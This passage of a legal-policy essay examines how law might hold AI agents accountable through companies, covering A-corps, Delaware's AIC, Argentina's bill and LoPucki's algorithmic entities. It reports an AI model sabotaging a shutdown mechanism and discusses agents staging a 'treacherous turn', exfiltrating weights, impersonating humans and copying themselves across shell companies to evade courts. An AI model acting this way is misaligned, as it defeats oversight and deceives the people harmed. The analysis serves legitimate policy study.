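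They expect such agents to respond to legal penalties much as they would to a slow computer. An agent tries another route when one is blocked or expensive, and a fine makes a route more expensive. This works even if the agent doesn't respect the law, as long as it learns about the penalty and paying it would make its goal harder to reach.

### What thick identity adds

A penalty also has to fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change what Betty does, so the law should treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna may confess to Betty's misdeeds or give her own property to Betty before a court can seize it. The law then has to punish both twins and should treat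 them as one agent.

Thick identity means drawing these boundaries among AI agents so that each unit the law deals with has reasonably stable goals. Greta Holm's contract-finding agent and its three sub-agents should count as one if they all work towards the same goal, but the sub-agent that writes to clients should count separately if it has started pursuing a different one. Nobody can reliably tell which is the case by inspecting them, because researchers can't yet read goals from a model's weights, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. An agent's model, instructions and memory may also be replaced one at a time until nothing of the original is left.

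Tests by Palisade Research in 2025 show how hard it is to find the boundary by experiment. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt said that the running copy was the only one and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. However, o3 resisted less when the researchers asked it to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself", and a boundary that changes with the wording of a prompt would be very hard to write into law.

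### Setting up an A-corp

Under the A-corp approach, the law would create a company, let agents run it, and hold the company responsible for what they do in its name. This is meant to avoid having to determine which agents share a goal.

Suppose Holm forms an A-corp to find delivery contracts and buy parts, and puts £50,000 into it. She has to disclose that she is its beneficial owner, and any later change of ownership takes effect only once it is publicly recorded, as with land in many places. The A-corp can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It gets a unique number and, if she wants one, a trade name. The number matters more because agents can easily read long strings of digits.

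The A-corp also gets a master key, a secret piece of data used to produce digital signatures. Holm gives it to the agent she has chosen as manager. Whoever holds the key can spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager keeps the key to itself and issues tokens, which are signed permissions that limit what the holder may do and for how long.

| Holder | What the token allows |
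|---|---|
| Tender reader | Read tenders for one week; spend nothing |
| Price calculator | View the accounts; change nothing |
| Parts buyer | Order vehicle parts for up to £10,000 from the A-corp's own account |

The manager can cancel any token without affecting the others, much as a company's IT department can cut off a stolen laptop. Each token can be traced back to the master key through the agents that issued it, which provides a record of who authorised what.

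When the parts buyer places an order, it presents its token. The tyre dealer checks the signature against a national registry, which holds the public half of each A-corp's key. Anyone can use the public half to verify a signature, but not to forge one. Web browsers run a similar check every time they open a secure site, and Arbel and colleagues expect the dealer's check to take milliseconds. The registry could also publish the limits on each agent's authority. An order for £12,000 would then fail, like a card payment over the customer's limit.

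If the order passes, it counts as the A-corp's own act. A company with human staff can sometimes escape liability by arguing that an employee was acting outside his job, but an A-corp has no such defence for a sub-agent, because the law does not recognise the sub-agent as a separate person. So if the buyer orders £9,000 of tyres and pays with a stranger's card, the A-corp still owes the dealer £9,000, and this time the dealer can sue a company that has money.

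The rule works less well for harm done without a certificate. Under the proposal, an act legally counts as an A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's certificate. That makes sense for contracts, where the other side can insist on seeing one. But an agent that breaks into a network has no reason to show a certificate, and the network's owner has no chance to ask for it. Arbel and colleagues accept that agents may lie about their identity and that market pressure does not protect pedestrians or neighbours. They would therefore eventually require A-corps for agents acting in public, and make businesses check credentials. There would then be fewer anonymous agents, but the victim of an act without a certificate would still need another way to trace it to a particular A-corp.

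It is also not entirely clear who could see Holm's name. If ownership is recorded publicly, presumably anyone could. But Arbel and colleagues compare an A-corp's credential to a credit card, which lets a shop verify the payment while the bank keeps the customer's identity private unless a court demands it. A registry could follow either model, though the injured cyclist would be better served by a public record and Holm by the credit card model.

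Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which use software for some of their governance. Arbel and colleagues see these laws as a precedent but would not copy the blockchain technology behind most DAOs, because its designers wanted to avoid governments and the use of real names.

### Why agents would guard the key

As described so far, the A-corp only makes a group of agents easier to sue. The proposal's most original claim is that an A-corp's agents will organise themselves into a unit with consistent goals, without anyone having to identify those goals.

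The argument starts from what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. An agent needs resources to achieve almost any goal, above all compute, the processing power it runs on. Agents would hold these resources through A-corps. An A-corp that makes good bargains has more to spend on its manager's goals, but if it harms someone, a court takes money away. The manager therefore has a reason to avoid harm even if it places no value on the law.

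The same reasoning applies to sharing control. If the manager gives broad authority to an agent with different goals, that agent may spend the A-corp's money on its own ends or commit offences for which the A-corp will be liable. The manager would have no legal remedy, because the courts would see only properly signed acts. The manager should therefore give broad authority only to agents whose goals it trusts.

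In one of the article's examples, two instances of the same model are asked to book flights, one to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. The Istanbul instance holds the key. At first it might let the other only compare the prices of cars to the airport, then add permissions as it gains confidence. The Copenhagen instance might accept these terms, since it can't book anything without an A-corp. Even an agent with quite different goals could do useful work under a narrow token, in return for some of the A-corp's compute to use as it likes. Arbel and colleagues point out that ordinary firms work in much the same way, since founders choose partners who share their plans but hire stock clerks who needn't share them.

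Managers will make mistakes, and Arbel and colleagues rely on selection to deal with them. If a manager gives broad authority to two agents with conflicting goals, each has a reason to spend the A-corp's money before the other does. The A-corp then runs out of funds, can't buy compute, and stops operating. Over time, the surviving A-corps should be the ones whose agents worked together, and users should learn which models manage them well.

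This is a clever argument because regulators would have to do little. But nobody has run an economy of A-corps, and several of the argument's steps are guesses about how one would work.

One untested assumption is that agents will protect a company's assets over months or years as a means to their goals. Arbel and colleagues offer an interactive simulation in which readers can change the legal payoffs and watch language models change their choices. This is fair evidence that models take account of penalties described to them, but it doesn't test whether they would do so while managing real money for a year, with the penalty uncertain and far off. An agent whose only goal is to finish today's booking may have no reason to preserve its A-corp after that.

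The case for giving AI agents a company also assumes that the agents managing it can judge whom to trust. An agent may be able to predict what an exact copy of itself will do, but Arbel and colleagues admit that it may not know its own goals, let alone those of a rival company's model. A dishonest message could also trick a manager into handing over authority, whatever the manager's goals.

Selection could take a long time, and A-corps that failed would hurt people who had dealt with them. It also favours companies that stay solvent, and those are not always the ones that behave well. An A-corp that regularly cheats people too poor to sue might do better than an honest competitor. Selection would be weaker still if failed A-corps were cheap to replace, although Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage managers from forming thousands of them.

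Holm owns the company and can take its money out whenever it can lawfully pay a dividend. Arbel and colleagues note in a footnote that a human owner would not naturally want to let an agent spend the profits on its own projects, and might wind up the A-corp instead. They suggest that owners of successful A-corps may find it worthwhile to let their agents use some of the assets as a kind of salary. If Holm doesn't, the agent's stake is limited to whatever Holm has left in the account for the work, which weakens the argument from resources.

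The size of that stake decides how much a penalty can deter. Suppose an agent could earn its A-corp £10,000 through a shortcut that would cause £400,000 of damage, with an even chance that a court makes the A-corp pay. An A-corp can lose no more than it owns. If *p* is the chance of having to pay, *D* the damage and *A* the assets, the expected loss is

*p* × (the smaller of *D* and *A*)

With £50,000 in the company, the expected loss is £25,000, and an agent that cares only about money should refuse the shortcut. With £15,000, the sum Harbour Vans had in the bank, the expected loss is £7,500 and the shortcut is worth taking. The agent would also lose future income if a profitable A-corp were closed, but this deters it only when the A-corp has good prospects. Thick identity therefore does not solve the problem of the empty entity, and in one respect makes it worse, because an empty A-corp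 cannot pay its victims and also fails to deter its agents.

### Why the owners would keep limited liability

Given this, it may seem odd that Arbel and colleagues want Holm to have the same protection as any other shareholder.

They give two reasons for limiting the owner's liability. The first is that making her pay would not deter harm in the cases they developed the A-corp for, where no human could practicably have prevented it and she had no precaution to take. They think it would also strike many people as unfair. The second is that limited liability would attract users. Someone who can send out an anonymous agent today needs an incentive to register a company, disclose her ownership and fund it.

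They rely on existing exceptions where a human could have prevented the harm. A court could pierce the veil on the usual grounds, including, in their view, too little capital. An owner who told the agents to do something wrongful would be liable for her own conduct, and so would someone who negligently built a dangerous system. Agency law would bind a person who authorised an A-corp to negotiate on her behalf. They want courts to apply these rules aggressively because agents multiply so easily. If that were not enough, they would accept wider veil piercing or even unlimited liability.

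The argument about deterrence applies less widely than it first appears to, because an owner who can't control what an agent does can still decide whether to use one, for which jobs, and how many. If she keeps the profits while strangers bear the larger losses, she will use agents where someone who bore all the losses would not. Akey and Appel found that pollution rose when parent companies gained protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Their study concerned chemical plants, but protecting the owners of agents could create a similar risk.

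The exceptions are also less dependable than the article suggests. In William Carlton's case, New York's highest court held that a taxi company's few assets and minimum insurance were not enough reason to pierce the veil. Gevurtz's recent cases mostly involved owners who had deceived creditors or taken money out of the company. Holm could disclose everything, take nothing from the account, and still leave her A-corp with far too little money for its work. Setting a minimum amount of capital or insurance in advance for each kind of activity would address this directly. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to have varying amounts of capital and customers to avoid those with too little, but the cyclist, who is not a customer, cannot make that choice.

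### An agent that behaves well until it is rich

AI safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which a capable system behaves well while it is weak and pursues harmful goals once it is strong enough to succeed. An A-corp might hasten such a turn by giving the system a lawful way to accumulate money. Years of good conduct would be no evidence against that risk, because a system planning such a turn would behave the same way until then.

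Arbel and colleagues reply that such a system would want resources anyway and would otherwise acquire them secretly. If it holds them through an A-corp, authorities can watch the accounts, seize the assets and dissolve the company. The system would also have more to lose by breaking the rules if it could pursue its goals lawfully. Many A-corps that profit from trade would have an interest in stopping any A-corp that threatened that trade, and could use the monitoring tools they had developed for their own sub-agents.

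They apply similar reasoning to an agent that copies its weights out of its developer's control. The copy would need compute to run, but it would have no property. Sellers of compute would prefer a customer they could sue, so the copy would struggle to buy any. This obstacle holds only if the copy can't steal compute or find a human willing to front for it.

The reply works for the early stages, when seizure would still be possible, but it doesn't answer the objection where it matters most. A system that has waited until it can win would presumably have moved its assets beyond reach first, and losing a lawful income would not deter it if it stood to gain enough. It is also doubtful that other A-corps would step in if many of them run on the same model. Arbel and colleagues expect some copies to share goals, and elsewhere suggest that governments might require varied training so that AI systems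 do not all have the same goals. They do not claim that A-corps would solve the problem alone. A cap on what an A-corp may own would fit their scheme, and they mention licensing rules that would let A-corps grow only as they earned trust. Such rules would slow a patient system, but it would still earn that trust by behaving well until it could win.

### Delaware's proposed trial

In July 2026 Delaware, where many American companies register, proposed a more cautious version. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, describe an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, in which an AI agent would manage daily business. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the rules. Nay had argued in 2023 that the laws of several states do not clearly prevent an AI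 agent from running a company with no human in charge. If he is right, the AIC would add supervision to something people could already attempt.

An AIC would have a single member, either a person or another entity, who would have to keep it adequately capitalised. The AIC would have to keep a log of its activities. The member would be liable for the AIC's debts only if they had failed to fund it properly or had used it to commit fraud or wilfully break the law.

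The exception for poor funding departs significantly from the taxi case. Judge Keating wanted to hold shareholders liable for starting a company with too little capital, but was outvoted. Delaware would write something close to his rule into the legal form and would also set capital requirements as a condition of admission, so a judge would already have rules to apply after an accident. How much protection this gives depends on the amounts required, which Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez do not specify.

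The companies would operate only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with special rules. A committee would decide which ones to admit. Its members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the chair of the state's AI commission, outside lawyers and technologists, and the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court. The Chief Justice is a surprising choice, because officials could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC, and the Supreme Court hears appeals from that court. Officials could also suspend an AIC or withdraw its authorisation. Each AIC would have to tell the people it deals with that it is a test entity without the state's endorsement, when the test ends, and how to complain. AICs could not engage in banking, and the programme would end after 30 months unless legislators acted on the results.

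These conditions would prevent anyone from forming AICs in bulk, at least during the trial, since a committee would examine each one. They would also make the trial less informative, because the results from carefully chosen, closely watched companies wouldn't show what would happen if anybody could form one for a small fee.

The plan is weaker on ownership. An AIC's single member can be an entity, so Kestrel could own one. If the AIC ran out of money, the exception for poor funding would give victims a claim against Kestrel, which has little besides its shares in Harbour Vans. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez do not mention any duty to name the humans behind a corporate member. The admission committee could ask for those names, but a permanent law that dropped the committee would need a rule requiring them. As of their July article, the AIC was still a proposal, and they were inviting AI companies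 to help develop it.

### Argentina's bill

Argentina's bill would go much further, but press accounts disagree about how far. Some describe companies with no humans at all, while others describe a human who is liable for everything. Much of the confusion seems to arise because the bill contains two separate provisions.

The first is the automated company. The definition, quoted in Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores*, covers any of the bill's types of company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. An automated company is therefore an ordinary company with a special status. It must declare its automation in its charter and put "Automatizada" in its name, which Arbel and colleagues dismiss as "a label, not a leash". The definition removes the need for workers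 but does not itself deal with owners or directors. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires, who concluded that the original text allowed boards made up of AI agents.

The second is a new type of company modelled on the DAO, whose governance and operation depend on a software protocol. According to legal analyses reported in The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), a DAO would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter to set it up and take on unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. Both forms would need a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply, and a director who configures or supervises an AI system would remain answerable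 for what it does.

If "at formation" means what it appears to mean, Holm's unlimited liability as promoter would cover the bills for setting up the DAO, but not £400,000 owed to a cyclist it injured three years later. Most victims would be harmed after formation, so she would not be liable to them.

The company pays for later harm from its own assets. Pessarini, in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, reports that if the people behind the company caused the harm intentionally, claimants could also pursue their personal property and prosecutors could charge them. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer she interviewed, doubts that this will help much, because it is hard to prove malice or fault when an algorithm made the decision. His doubt is reasonable for agents that act unexpectedly, but a person who told an agent to commit fraud may well have left the instructions in its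 records.

The bill draws on academic work by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic. His design included supervisory bodies, insurance, a committee of humans who would share liability, and an off switch. Maximiliano Firtman, an AI expert whom Pessarini quotes, says the bill does not specify these. The insurance and the committee would have paid the cyclist, so their absence is more serious than that of the switch.

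| | A-corp | Delaware's AIC | Argentina's automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Humans, whom it must disclose | One person or entity | No special disclosure of beneficial owners |
| Link between an act and the company | Signature checked against a public registry | Activity log and notice to counterparties | Declaration in the charter and a word in the name |
| Money behind it | No fixed minimum | Capital requirements and a duty to maintain funding | Company assets; no insurance specified |
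| When the people behind it pay | Veil piercing or their own wrongdoing | Poor funding, fraud or wilful violation | Intentional harm |

The rest of the reform would make ownership harder to follow. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, says that one person could use a single-member company of any type, and that single-member companies could own other single-member companies, so a chain like Holm's could be as long as she liked. Registries could not issue rules that restrict or condition the new law, so they might struggle to add an ownership check that Congress had left out. FARN's *El Senado de remate* (2026), a joint statement by civil-society groups that oppose the government's wider programme, complains that the reform would blur who really owns a company, and these provisions seem to justify that complaint.

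President Javier Milei defends the bill by arguing that a defined legal category lets regulators pursue a named company instead of a piece of software. Arbel and colleagues agree with the aim, but think the bill's omissions leave it open to historian Yuval Noah Harari's criticism of giving AI legal personhood.

The government has since moved towards its critics on one point. In August 2026 a Senate committee resumed work on the bill, Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado*. The same month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling party's senators, announced that they would seek to amend it to require automated companies to have responsible humans, according to iProfesional. How much this helps depends on whether the responsible human would be financially liable or only named.

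A separate bill in the lower house, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also recognise automated companies and DAOs. According to its summary, registration would take no more than 24 hours. Unlike the government's version, it lists the identification of beneficial owners among its subjects.

In late September the government's bill was still in committee, but some of its less contentious parts had taken effect. Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* describes a resolution by the Inspección General de Justicia, the companies registry for the city of Buenos Aires. The resolution drops the compulsory professional review of new companies' papers, postpones some checks until after registration, and lets a company give an electronic address as its official domicile. Argentina has not yet allowed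 AI agents to run companies under the bill, but it has already made companies quicker to form and left some without a physical address for a claimant to visit.

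## The case against letting agents act through companies

A shell company gives a money launderer a name to sign with, a bank account, and some protection if things go wrong. Critics of the A-corp and of Argentina's automated company think a company would do the same for an AI agent, which needs it even more. A launderer is a person and can rent a warehouse without a company, but an agent can't, because American law treats robots as property, as Michalski explains in *How to Sue a Robot* (2018).

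These critics would bar agents from acting through companies and hold humans responsible for what agents do. One obstacle is that existing company law may already let agents act through companies.

### A company with no members

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested that software with its own income could operate through a company that nobody owns. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible American form whose owners, called members, can arrange most of its affairs in a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps. If Greta Holm used it for her contract-finding agent, it would go like this:

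1. Holm forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever the agent decides.
3. She transfers to the LLC the agent's computer and any rights in its software.
4. She withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

The law still wouldn't recognise the agent as a person, but it would recognise the LLC, and the agent would decide what the LLC does. Outsiders could sue the LLC, and the state could dissolve it. Bayern notes that the agent would need some way to hire a lawyer, since a company that doesn't answer a lawsuit usually loses it.

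Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, objects to the last step. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so on his reading it stops being an LLC when the last member leaves. Bayern answers that a definition can't override a statute's operative provisions, and that several states already let LLCs exist without members so that lawyers can form them in advance. A model statute dissolves an LLC after 90 days without a member, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Even if that rule applies, dissolution only begins a winding-up period, which can last for years, and the LLC can still own property and sue during that time.

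Scherer's broader worry is that judges would find the whole arrangement absurd, and he has a point, because a rule that lets a lawyer keep an unused company on the shelf is weak support for a company that trades forever without an owner. But Bayern has a second method that doesn't need the rule. Holm could form two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Each LLC would still have a member, as the statute requires, but no human member. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) doubts that the memberless version is legal but accepts that the pair would work, even though he wants to stop such companies.

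LoPucki also tried something similar with a Delaware corporation, a form that Bayern had ruled out because it needs human directors. He formed BA 230 Corporation with a charter that replaced the board with an LLC. Delaware accepted the charter and a later annual report that named no director, and it still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017. The experiment is good evidence of what a registry will accept, though no judge had to rule on it.

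An owner could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen almost at random and paid a little to join, whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. Twenty have promised to vote no, so no proposal can get more than 980 votes. In a shorter piece for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether such a company really differs from one with no members.

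He also thinks cases against these companies would reach court too late for judges to undo much. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC and sue. It is hard to see what the neighbours have lost, or who should get the house if the court dissolves the LLC. A victim with an unpaid claim would be much more sympathetic than these neighbours, so the example probably makes courts look more helpless than they would be.

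For the method to work, only one American state has to allow it, because courts in other states generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. In Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern said regulators would find such structures very hard to prevent even if they wanted to.

### Why LoPucki expects crime

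LoPucki calls a company an algorithmic entity if an algorithm makes its decisions and no human takes part. A person who wrote the algorithm doesn't count as taking part once he can no longer change it.

LoPucki suggests several reasons why someone might pay to set up a business and then give up control of it. The founder could program the company to send her its surplus. A charitable donor might trust an algorithm to follow his instructions more faithfully than a foundation would, and a terrorist might want attacks to continue without him. Some people would do it out of curiosity, as some have released computer viruses that earned them nothing. A founder might also want to avoid liability. If Holm told the algorithm only to maximise profit, gave up control, and it later arranged a fraud, prosecutors might be unable to prove that she had intended one.

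LoPucki expects companies run by algorithms to do best in crime because having no human in charge helps most there. A human criminal may stop out of pity, or because he fears prison or what his family will think. An algorithm has no such limits unless somebody programs them in. LoPucki imagines one that matches hired killers with customers and launders its fees through layers of shell companies.

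In another of LoPucki's examples, an algorithm encrypts people's files and collects ransoms in bitcoin. It wouldn't need a company to do this, but it would need one to spend the money, because without a legal identity it can't lease an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier who cheats it. It could invent a human identity, but somebody might discover the fraud at any time, and business partners would eventually expect to meet the person. A company would give it a lawful identity. People are used to dealing with different employees of the same company, so the staff could hide the fact that no human gives the orders.

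Copying makes it harder for a court to stop an algorithm that acts through companies. LoPucki found that founders could form a company for as little as seventy dollars in some places, and within an hour in others for a higher fee. The algorithm can then copy itself into the new company. If a court seizes the assets of one company, the others can keep operating. A human with several companies would have to either recruit people he could trust to run them or run them all himself, and running them all himself would give a court a reason to treat them as one.

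LoPucki illustrates the advantage with ten jurisdictions that are each considering a ban on algorithmic entities, with a 90 per cent chance of adopting it. An algorithm with a company in each can expect one to survive on average. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

compared with 10 per cent for an algorithm that has only one company.

Bayern argued that none of this adds much danger, since an algorithm can already do nearly everything a company can with the help of one willing person. LoPucki replies that the helper matters, because police can arrest him and he may refuse to go along with something terrible. LoPucki is right about the helper, but an algorithm prepared to arrange murders would almost certainly put a false name on a form too, and Bayern points out that its promoter could do the same. Barring agents from using companies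 would therefore stop the law-abiding agents first.

LoPucki's argument also doesn't apply very well to the A-corp. Holm could wind up her A-corp if its agents misbehaved, whereas an algorithmic entity, by definition, has nobody who can do that. The two become more similar if the owner stops checking on the company, as a busy owner might.

Arbel and colleagues disagree with LoPucki about deterrence less than they seem to. LoPucki says nobody can deter an algorithmic entity from its goals, but he distinguishes those goals from the means it uses to reach them. Arbel and colleagues claim only that penalties can change the means, and even that is doubtful when an algorithm can replace the penalized company for seventy dollars.

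### What LoPucki blames in company law

LoPucki traces the danger to several features of company law that predate AI. An algorithm can take exclusive control of most types of company in most countries. Companies can move to another jurisdiction, or change into another type of company, without moving their operations. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they create, and they have little reason to ask because they compete to sell company charters.

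He proposed that governments regulate the design of advanced AI systems directly, ban algorithms from controlling companies, make every company disclose its beneficial owners, and trace international payments in real time. He doubted that they would do all this soon enough. He also warned that algorithmic entities might lobby against the reforms. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that companies have a constitutional right to spend money on elections, and donors have often hidden this spending behind layers of companies.

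His pessimism about disclosure was partly mistaken. He cited an estimate that an ownership bill had a 1 per cent chance of passing, but Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act three years after his article appeared. The Treasury later exempted nearly every company the Act had covered, so he was closer to the truth about the result.

### A search for an owner that finds no one

FATF's definition of a beneficial owner assumes that every chain of companies ends with a human, and LoPucki notes that it does not account for algorithmic entities.

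Holm's two LLCs own each other, so a search for the owner of either one leads only to the other. Investigators have dealt with such circles for years. Tax Justice Network describes a man called John who sets up two companies that own each other. No human appears in the ownership chain, but John runs the bank accounts and signs the contracts, so investigators can identify him as the person in control. If an AI agent makes those decisions instead, investigators can't find a human by looking at either ownership or control.

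FATF's definition of a beneficial owner still works for two of the four arrangements that Tax Justice Network described, those with a human in control. The group also treats simple automation as human control. Someone who programs a company to buy gold below one price and sell it above another controls the company through those instructions, much as a settlor shapes a trust.

The definition of a beneficial owner starts to fail when an AI system makes decisions that even its developers can't predict. A founder with no technical background who pays for an AI service may have no real influence over what the company does, though a register can still list him as an owner if he owns the shares. In the hardest case, someone only asks an open-source AI to make money, and it forms companies without being told to. That person may own no part of the companies and may not know they exist.

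FATF's last step in identifying who is behind a company is to record a senior manager. A pair of LLCs run by an agent has no such person, so whoever fills in the form must leave the field blank, invent a name or hire someone. Hiring someone is easy, because nominee directors are available for the purpose. LoPucki describes a market in which their contracts require them to follow instructions from an "authorized person" and let the client dismiss them at any time. The busiest nominees have each held more than 4,000 directorships.

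Suppose Paul Reed takes such a job and gets his instructions by email. The register would contain a real name, backed by a valid passport, and the entry would look just like that of an ordinary company whose shares are spread among many small investors. Reed himself might not know whether a human was writing the emails. Under Britain's rule, the company would instead report that nobody qualifies as a beneficial owner, so the register would at least show that none had been identified.

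LoPucki still sees some use in asking companies who controls them. A company run by an algorithm would have to admit that or falsely name a human, and investigators say that front men usually confess when confronted. If Reed confessed, investigators would learn that he took orders, which is useful, but he couldn't tell them who gave the orders.

Andrés Knobel, the lead beneficial ownership researcher at Tax Justice Network, proposes a stricter rule. In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), he imagines an agent asked to design the most appealing shoe. To find out whether it has succeeded, the agent decides to sell the shoes, so it impersonates a human and forms a company. He writes that such "humanless companies" may already exist, and that perhaps nobody is checking.

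Knobel would require every company to have at least one verified human who is personally liable. He would suspend online company formation until officials can reliably detect fake videos, and require the human to appear in person, for example at a police station or bank. Countries could also require a resident, or require a licensed professional to confirm that the human exists. The check would apply again whenever a company changed hands, since an agent could otherwise buy a ready-made company.

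These checks would stop the shoe-selling agent and break up the circular pairs. They are much weaker against someone who is paid to accept liability. A person with no savings could agree, for a few hundred pounds, to be the liable human for fifty companies, and a victim who sued him would collect nothing. Every honest founder would also have to go to the police station. Knobel's rule reliably gives victims someone to sue, but he would need to add insurance or a limit on the number of companies per person so that the defendant could pay.

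### Harari and Milei

The argument became public in June 2026, when President Javier Milei defended Argentina's bill in the *Financial Times* and the historian Yuval Noah Harari replied there. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* reports that accountability was one of Harari's central concerns. A court can jail an executive but not an AI system, so the system may take risks and exploit loopholes that a human would avoid. A country that recognised non-human companies could end up with powerful organisations and no human directly responsible for their decisions.

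The presidency published an answer on 18 June, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Milei, 2026). Milei argues that greater risks strengthen the case for legal personality, because a company has assets that its victims can claim. He would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection at all. He adds that humans also look for loopholes, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron.

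Milei also accuses Harari of inconsistency. Harari had written that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI, and that the AI would do everything in its power to avoid it. Milei replies that, if so, the AI has more at stake than an executive who faces prison, and will probably be more cautious.

Milei is right that a company with money is better for victims than an anonymous agent. But legal personality only lets a company hold money that could be used to pay victims, and somebody still has to provide that money.

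His point about bankruptcy is weaker. An AI that would do anything to keep its company in business might well start cheating when the company got into trouble, as human managers sometimes do. The threat of bankruptcy also works only if the agent's existence is tied to the company's. If the agent can copy itself into a new company first, it loses little more than the old company's assets.

Harari also compared AI companies with the Dutch East India Company. Milei objects that the Company's power came from the state, which let it govern territory, keep an army and sign treaties. This is a fair correction to the analogy, but a company can lobby without an army, so the worry about political influence remains.

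### Making humans pay instead

The alternative is to treat the agent as a tool and let the people it harms sue those who made, ran or used it. Balkin argues that businesses shouldn't be free to push the harm their algorithms cause onto the public, and he compares that harm to pollution. LoPucki's ban on algorithmic control would have a similar purpose, since he wants to prevent crimes for which no human is responsible.

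If Holm's agent defrauded a client, the client could sue Holm for what she told it to do or failed to check. The deployer might be liable for running it without reasonable safeguards, and the developer for training a model that readily commits fraud. The developer and the deployer are often the most useful defendants, because they are more likely to have money and can change how thousands of agents behave.

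The forum post *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models* argues that legal personhood for AI could give developers a reason to release the most autonomous systems they can build. Under the proposal it criticises, a more capable system would receive more legal personhood, and so would shield its developer from more liability.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, add a philosophical objection to treating agents like companies. Unlike a company, an AI agent does not consist of people or act through them. They discuss the philosopher Philip Pettit's argument that holding a company responsible gives its shareholders a reason to supervise the managers. They reject this argument even for companies, and it would be weaker still for an algorithmic entity with no human shareholders. Their objection concerns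 moral responsibility, and they accept that company law could serve as a precedent for giving robots legal personhood.

Some American states have already refused to give AI legal personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants and the weather, among other things.

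These laws probably don't prevent what LoPucki fears. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes legal identity for an AI system from the fictional legal personhood that companies have. Bayern's method doesn't require a state to recognise the agent, because the LLC is the legal person and the agent only decides what the LLC does. A law aimed at his method would have to regulate who may run a company. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would do this by barring AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers. It would also make humans and companies responsible for the harm AI systems cause.

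Even if agents were kept out of management, Holm could still make Harbour Vans the agent's principal. Anyone who wants direct liability to reach humans therefore has to limit the protection that ordinary companies give their owners, or rely on the deployer and the developer.

Another objection to direct liability, from Arbel and colleagues, is that sometimes a victim can't sue anyone who could have prevented the harm. LoPucki acknowledges a version of this problem, which scholars call the accountability gap. He cites a 2010 literature survey in which most writers expected limited legal personhood for machines, combined with strict liability, to become a good way to close the gap.

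Bhargava and Velasquez deny that every bad event must leave somebody to blame. But the law can make someone pay without blaming them. Suppose a deployer runs 100,000 agents for a year and expects them to cause £5 million of harm that it has no way to prevent. Strict liability would add £50 a year to the cost of each agent:

£5,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = £50

Under strict liability, victims could collect, customers who gained less than £50 from an agent would stop using it, and the deployer would have a reason to look for precautions nobody has thought of yet. That answers much of the objection, but it doesn't give the agent itself any reason to behave better. Arbel and colleagues want the A-corp to provide that reason.

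It works less well for a published model that someone without savings runs on his own computer. There is no separate deployer to sue, and the developer gave the model away, so it has no customers to charge the £50 to. Making the developer pay anyway might stop developers from publishing capable models for free. An A-corp wouldn't help the victim unless the user had chosen, or been forced, to form one and put money into it.

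## What to count when copies cost almost nothing

Registration fees, minimum capital and limited liability all apply to one company at a time. An owner who can add companies cheaply can therefore change what these rules cost him without changing his business. LoPucki expects algorithms to exploit this by moving between cheap companies, while Arbel and colleagues expect the expense and nuisance of forming companies to keep the number down. Supporters of registering agents have to decide what counts as one agent before they can count them.

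### The price of one more

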